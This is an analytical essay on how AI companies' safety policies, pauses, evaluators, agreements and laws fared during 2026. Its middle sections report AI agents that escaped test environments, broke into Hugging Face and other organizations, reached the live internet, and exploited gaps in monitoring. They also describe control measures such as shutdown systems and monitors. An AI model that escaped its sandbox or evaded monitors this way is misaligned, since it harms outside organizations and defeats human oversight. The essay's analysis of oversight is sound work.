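A safety test can also become less reliable when failing it is expensive. If a result would stop a $10 billion project, managers have a strong reason to find it inconclusive. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February, according to Williams and Freund. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could mislead everyone about the danger. A milder consequence makes it easier to be honest, but an honest result then leads to less action. I see no easy solution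 except to have someone other than the managers judge the test.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

The pledge was never quite that firm. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed a danger threshold or was about to. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed interim measures while the company prepared the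 required safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, earlier versions required security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing them, but version 3.0 makes this a recommendation to the industry.

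Some duties to delay survive, but they depend on rivals and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model is careful | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
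| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No duty to delay |

The last row describes the most likely situation in a close race, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models. If Anthropic lacks the evidence, the default is to go ahead. A stricter policy would require a delay unless Anthropic had good evidence that a careless rival was close behind. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the rules don't cover. That statement of intent has some value, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

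Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was that a careful company that stops alone leaves careless ones to set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the pledge had never forced it to stop.

Williams and Freund answer that the old pledge discouraged Anthropic from going ahead, because releasing a model in breach of it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Publishing a report that admits a high risk and then releasing the model anyway probably won't. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They worry that other companies will cite Anthropic to justify lowering their own standards, without copying its new reports. If collective action is the problem, they say, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They would also have liked more promises that don't depend on what others do, such as a minimum budget for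 safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

They became more favorable, mainly because they think the new Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals make Anthropic more open, though the company still largely reports on itself. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and explain why the company thought the benefits justified the risks. The loss of the pledge worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if this was false. They prefer a company to say openly that it can't meet a standard alone.

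I mostly agree that an honest policy is better than one nobody intends to follow. But besides making an old exception visible, the change weakened the default safeguards. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. As a result, a board member who wants to object to a release can no longer point to a rule and has to persuade others instead.

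### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards that it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm (which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).
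- OpenAI says publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, because a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses will use that system instead. The company says the third condition should prevent a race to the bottom.

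That condition would stop companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but they could still all end up just above the worst one. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 80 when a rival releases a model at 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still be the more careful of the two, provided it could also meet the condition about overall risk.

Small increases in risk add up, so it is not obvious that OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival without meaningfully raising the total risk. For example, if the rival creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points, OpenAI might well call that increase not meaningful. If five developers reason the same way, they raise the total from 2% to 3%, even though each is right about its own share.

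Critics also objected to the rest of the revision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would address persuasion through other rules. This position is consistent, but it means fewer capabilities can trigger a halt.

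Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to weaken their safety commitments in response to what other companies do. Anthropic needs the approval of its board and trust to do so, while OpenAI needs to make a public statement. Outsiders can verify OpenAI's requirement more easily, but rivals' conduct could still influence a release without triggering this requirement, because OpenAI's advisory group already considers other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are good enough.

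### What the companies stopped in 2026

The table lists the main stops and delays of the year. Reinforcement learning, which appears in several rows, is training by trial and reward. The model can often run code and use tools during this training, so a mistake can affect computers outside the company.

| Date | Company | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
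| April | Anthropic | Tests showed that Mythos could exploit unknown security flaws | General release | About two months | Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, went on sale on 9 June |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; some research use of models with tools | Two weeks for the training | Research work resumed piece by piece |
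| August | OpenAI | The same attack, and a forecast that Astra might be Critical | The largest planned reinforcement learning run; many Astra workloads | Until 28 August for the run | The run went ahead |
| August | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organizations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear |
| By mid-September | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |
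| 20 September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access in training |
| Late September | OpenAI | Poor results in safety tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | GPT-6.2 came out |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Doubts about progress on safety | The start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks | Decision due in January |

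In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI cut off research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked them one at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that its monitoring hadn't covered all the training and research runs in which models used tools.

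OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for an agent to escape undetected by its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original escape to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause and is probably a mistake for 20 September.

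In November the company introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported. Previously, each research project needed its own shutdown method. Being able to stop everything this quickly and restart it part by part will probably make it easier for a leader to order a pause.

Other releases went ahead besides Fable 5 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and, according to the list of posts on its *Safety* page, a specialized model called GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Neither Google nor SpaceX appears in the table. They may have had fewer problems, looked for them less, or said less about them.

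### Astra and the promise to halt

GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of a written threshold. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it with stronger safeguards.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI held back its largest training run and many other Astra projects, but it continued smaller runs and evaluations, along with some Astra training that met the new security requirements. On a generous reading, those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, so work that met them could continue. A stricter reading would have required OpenAI to stop development until it had written the standard.

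I lean toward the stricter reading, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, eleven days after the forecast. So the company was working out what its rule required while the rule was already in force. Still, the rule had some effect. Without a Critical category, managers would not have been formally required to ask whether the big run should wait, and customers might have got Astra with weaker safeguards.

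The first release came four weeks after the forecast. That may have been enough time, and OpenAI says it gathered more evidence in between. But anyone who read "halt further development" in 2025 probably expected a longer gap.

The policies were written mainly for finished models that might help criminals, but several of the 2026 stops happened because the company had lost control of a model during research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, tries to close this gap by proposing structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be "safety cases", like those in aviation or nuclear power, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. If the company makes it binding, someone will have to approve a document before training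 continues, and a late or unconvincing document would be a reason to stop.

### What set off the stops, and what they cost

Three of the eight stops in the table followed an incident: OpenAI's pauses in July and September and Anthropic's in August. The hold on OpenAI's largest run followed both an incident and a forecast. Anthropic limited Mythos, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. Anthropic acted furthest in advance in November, when it delayed a model it hadn't yet begun to train. Meta has said too little about Muse for that stop to be classified.

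Companies held back releases because of tests, but stopped training mostly after something had gone wrong. They have had years of practice at testing finished models and much less at judging whether a training run is safe. This is worrying if the most dangerous failures happen during training, where the first incident could be too severe to recover from. The November delay is encouraging for the same reason, but it is only one example and may not mark a new habit.

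Most of the stops with a known length were short. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days and didn't cover exactly the same work. No training pause known to have ended was long enough to use up a lead of several months, so the record doesn't show what a leading company would do if caution meant losing first place.

OpenAI says that its new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a sum. Its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it watches. If that model use were a quarter of all the company's computing, monitoring would add about 5% to its computing bill, which is a lot of money but not a threat to the business. OpenAI also concedes that its new requirements slow releases. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have lost it customers in a disappointing autumn, but nobody outside the company can separate that effect from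 the effect of GPT-6.2's weak reception.

As far as outsiders can tell, managers made all these decisions. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, and Zuckerberg disclosed Meta's. No policy is known to have forced a reluctant chief executive to stop.

### Amodei's promise on listing day

At Anthropic's November listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, which included being confident that the company's systems would "remain under human control". Hindustan Times reported that he also said the hardest safety work was still to come and that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

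This promise is broader but weaker than Anthropic's policy. It covers training as well as release and makes no exception for when rivals are careless, so it appears to restore much of what the company removed in February. But it sets no threshold or test, and no consequence for breaking it. Amodei is presumably the person who has to be confident. A shareholder or customer who thought he had broken the promise would find it hard to prove, and American courts usually treat such general assurances as too vague to sue over.

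Eleven days after the listing, he delayed the next model's pretraining. The delay fits his promise better than it fits the written policy, which didn't obviously require one. It is good evidence that he meant what he said, at least when Anthropic had plenty of cash and no finished model waiting for customers. But a rule is needed for times when a leader doesn't already want to wait, such as when he is tired, a rival has just released something better, and he has persuaded himself that the tests are probably fine.

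The January decision would be a good occasion for Anthropic to add what is missing by publishing, before the six weeks are up, what results would satisfy it and who will judge them. The public would then know if it started training without those results.

### Safety, security, lawyers or reputation

Companies say they stopped for safety. The way they restarted is better evidence of what worried them.

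OpenAI's summer and September pauses look mainly like security measures. The company cut research systems off from the internet, repaired flaws and improved its monitoring, then resumed. Eleven days is enough time to patch software but hardly enough to learn why a model tried to escape or to train it not to. By contrast, OpenAI said it held its largest run because it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, and better security cannot show that a model will behave as intended. GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay are also consistent with concern about the models themselves.

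Fear of lawsuits must have played some part. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and breaking into other people's computers is a kind of harm courts understand. California sued the company in November. The attorney general counted 80 incidents and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came after the pauses, so it can't have caused them, but OpenAI's lawyers could surely see in July that something like it was coming.

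Companies' own safety policies may be difficult to enforce by law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet Californian and European requirements, and says that its internal practices go further than those laws require. Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in separate documents. A regulator who holds a company to its published promises might therefore be able to enforce only the more modest ones in these compliance documents.

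Concern for its reputation explains OpenAI's announcements better than it explains the repairs. OpenAI could have tried to look careful by announcing a pause and changing little, but it rebuilt part of its research systems and now pays for extra monitoring every day. Axios reported that the company also insisted its August measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The Astra forecast partly supports that claim, but the first restrictions came immediately after the attack.

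My best guess is that security explains most of OpenAI's training pauses, that concern about the models explains the held-back releases and Anthropic's last delay, and that lawyers and public relations made all of these decisions easier to approve. A long pause after a worrying test, with no incident, little publicity and customers waiting, would be much stronger evidence that a leader had put safety first. Nothing on the 2026 list quite fits. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, although the industry was watching OpenAI by then.

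## Employees, agreements and law: pressures that could let companies slow together

A chief executive deciding whether to hold back a model weighs what the company will lose by waiting against what it might lose by rushing. Staff, courts and regulators can increase the losses from rushing, and an agreement or law that binds rivals can reduce the losses from waiting. Outside inspectors can also show each company what the others are doing, which matters because few leaders will slow down if they have only a rival's word that it is slowing too.

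### Staff who leave, refuse or speak out

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison reported 1,324 names by early August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but they wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

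The letter is a poor example of staff putting pressure on their bosses, because some of the bosses signed it too, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories openly accepted that no lab could risk slowing down alone. They sound more like players in an assurance game, who would slow down if they were confident that the others would too.

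Staff at Google and OpenAI had used a letter in this way earlier in the year, when the government was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use. They wrote that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

Resignations put more pressure on one company, Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, quit on 8 September and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the decade at 10%. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, backed the warning and gave a probability above 10%, according to Malone's *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Hubinger also acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and he kept his job. Three days later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave other reasons,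 so the timing doesn't prove that his staff influenced him, but it would have been awkward to say nothing.

Amodei describes a gentler kind of pressure in his second essay on pacing, which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi points out that a candidate who wants the job has a reason to name whatever Anthropic likes to hear. The method probably also works better for practices that are easy to adopt than for a six-month delay.

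Employees can lose their jobs for speaking out. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI is right, other employees will now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

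Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies, The Hill reported. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, in The Stanford Review, notes that California's SB 53, passed in 2025, includes whistleblower protections. These protect employees who assess or manage the gravest risks when they report a danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. They don't cover outside evaluators, so the law may not help someone in Balesni's position.

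Staff can also push for speed, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in 2023. They are likely to push hardest when a share sale is close, as it will be at Anthropic in early 2027, or when a rival has just pulled ahead. A researcher who resigns in protest often joins another developer, which may slow her old company without slowing the industry.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wrote that AI was starting to help build its own successors, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed how badly agents could misbehave. Within six to twelve months, he warned, stronger misaligned agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed three steps:

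1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before work on it continued. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.
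3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with inspections to verify it.

Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the internal use of unreleased models, the danger that worried Amodei most.

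Both leading companies went further on 30 November. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The wait Amodei thinks is right for all developers is therefore four to six times as long as the one he will accept for his company alone. This gap is an unusually direct public measure of how much competition changes a leader's choice.

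On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The two men wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They also said that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

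OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Pachocki has admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release, whereas OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among the companies.

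### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access, but on quite different terms. METR works at both companies. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
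| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six people with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; to publish what employees tell it, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof |
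| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; the scope of a second study is still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

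None of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety promises, the first job Amodei's plan gave evaluators. thezvi welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of what Altman pledged, and the three researchers OpenAI fired agree. OpenAI presented the projects as fulfilling the White House accord of September, a looser promise. In that accord, Google, Meta and SpaceX publicly promised an outside auditor or evaluator, but not the employee-like access that Amodei proposed.

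METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic's pace shows some of what access can achieve, although METR began the study before the embedding program. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, which management had not declared. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, in which case some of the best evidence about the race can't be made public without making the race worse, though a regulator could read it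 in private.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies are another weakness. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab with which they do other significant business. The companies also choose their own evaluators, rather than letting somebody else choose as the Gujarat pollution experiment did.

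### Why a joint slowdown needs inspectors and a government

As an invented example, suppose several companies agree to slow down, and one of them can gain $1 billion a month by secretly carrying on. If the others find out, the agreement collapses, which costs the cheat $6 billion. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, cheating lasts ten months on average and brings in $10 billion, which more than covers the loss. With a 25% chance, it lasts four months on average and brings in only $4 billion. The break-even point is a one-in-six chance per month, so inspectors needn't catch everything, but they do need to see internal research as well as releases.

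Competition law is a more awkward obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow down AI could fall into this category, and that a safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that arrangement wouldn't commit any of them to slowing down.

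An existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection from antitrust liability. Amodei acknowledged the problem in a footnote and suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The companies apparently had no such waiver in early November, when *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was still offering them advice. Congress could create an exemption. It could also require every developer to meet the same standard, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another. Companies can legally lobby for such a law together.

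A leader who says that competition law prevents companies from agreeing on speed has a point, but he can still let in outside evaluators, publish his own company's thresholds or delay a model without such an agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign. Each company promised four things:

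- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it sets no limit on speed. At Meta and SpaceX, the board committee would still depend on a controlling founder. The accord also leaves safety to each company, which is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That suits Zuckerberg, who praised the promised audits and called the accord a starting point for industry standards.

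The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that some of these might later become law. Those meetings could turn into Amodei's second step. But Trump's signature doesn't suspend the Sherman Act, so the executives would still need legal protection before discussing how fast to go.

Trump opposes slowing down. He rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported that he also praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

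### A cartel, or a gift to China

Malone's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large developers from newcomers, who can't afford the lawyers and audits. Malone compares these developers with the big Chicago meatpackers, which supported federal inspection before the 1906 act and could meet its demands more easily than small competitors. But Malone also calls the act a landmark of food safety, so the comparison also supports the view that a rule can help the largest companies and still protect the public.

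Whether the rules would hurt newcomers depends on whom they cover. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would apply only to developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million of AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small start-up would be exempt. A stronger objection is that the leading companies would compete less with each other, so their customers would wait longer for better models and perhaps pay more. That drawback is a good reason to have a public authority set the limits instead of the companies.

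Others fear that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei shares this fear, which is one of his reasons for calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, and he thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. That reaction is a bad sign for the third step, since Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections under a plan it considers hostile.

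The two objections also weaken each other. A cartel of American developers couldn't charge high prices for long if Chinese developers could quickly overtake them once they slowed down. If overtaking them would take longer, the American companies have more time to be careful than they tend to admit.

### Fines and a quarter's revenue

Several laws already apply to frontier developers, or soon will. The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $17 billion, or $128,000 a minute.

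| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | In Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; report serious incidents | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days, if turnover is steady |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
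| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 to 23 minutes |

Anthropic also backed SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois. The state fines alone are too small to affect a release date. The laws have more effect by making incidents known. lockestep1776 notes in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that a developer covered by both California's and New York's laws has to meet the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. None of this amounts to a full audit. Under SB 53, a large developer has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire one.

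The maximum European fine is substantial compared with the sales a company might gain by rushing a release. Suppose Anthropic skips a required risk assessment and releases a model one quarter earlier, gaining $8 billion in sales, the amount it would have lost from a quarter without growth. At its third-quarter pace, its turnover is $68 billion a year, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, or a quarter of the extra sales. If the company thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying that fine, it would expect to lose $500 million, or about 6% of the extra sales.

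More generally, 3% of a year's turnover equals 12% of a quarter's revenue, so any release that raises the quarter's revenue by more than 12% brings in more than the fine. This somewhat overstates the gain from rushing, because sales aren't profit. If half of each extra dollar went on costs, the release would have to raise revenue by 24%, which is still less than the 47% by which Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter.

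The actual fine would be lower still for a company growing this fast, because it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $10 billion at the start of 2026, so its 2025 revenue must have been lower, and a fine imposed in 2026 could not have exceeded about $300 million, under 4% of the $8 billion. European regulators can also order a model off the market, and the threat of losing every European customer would matter far more to a chief executive than the fine.

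### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits can cost much more than these fines. Meta's child-safety settlement may cost thousands of times the largest state fine in the table, but it came seven years after investors' first warnings. A chief executive deciding on a release this month may not expect to still be in charge when the company has to settle a lawsuit over it.

AI developers may already be liable for harm under existing law. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues that ordinary rules on negligence and defective products apply to them, and that they lack the legal shield that protects websites from suits over what users post. Amodei wants to keep these rules, and argued in his November essay that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed an AI law.

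Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for and that victims can trace to it, such as a break-in by one of its AI agents. Amodei accepts that liability alone isn't enough. Insurers could help by charging careless developers more, but Anthropic has warned investors that the worst risks may be too large to insure, in which case premiums wouldn't discourage them.

### What Congress could pass

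A federal law could bind all American developers at once. The midterm elections of November 2026 made such a law more likely. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

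A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks is possible because several Republicans also want stricter rules. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects it to be very hard to get that many votes for strong rules at today's level of concern.

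Congress might also pass a weak federal law that stops states from making stronger ones. Amodei opposes this and wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum. Supporters of a single national standard reply that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so fifty sets of rules make little sense. States can also drop their own laws under pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In April 2026, xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before the law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a much weaker one.

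Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports to Congress and emergency shutdown systems could win enough votes to survive a veto. Companies and the public would learn more about what rivals are doing from the first two. Neither would give anyone the power to stop a model, so a leader who wanted to wait 90 days would still have to decide whether to wait alone.
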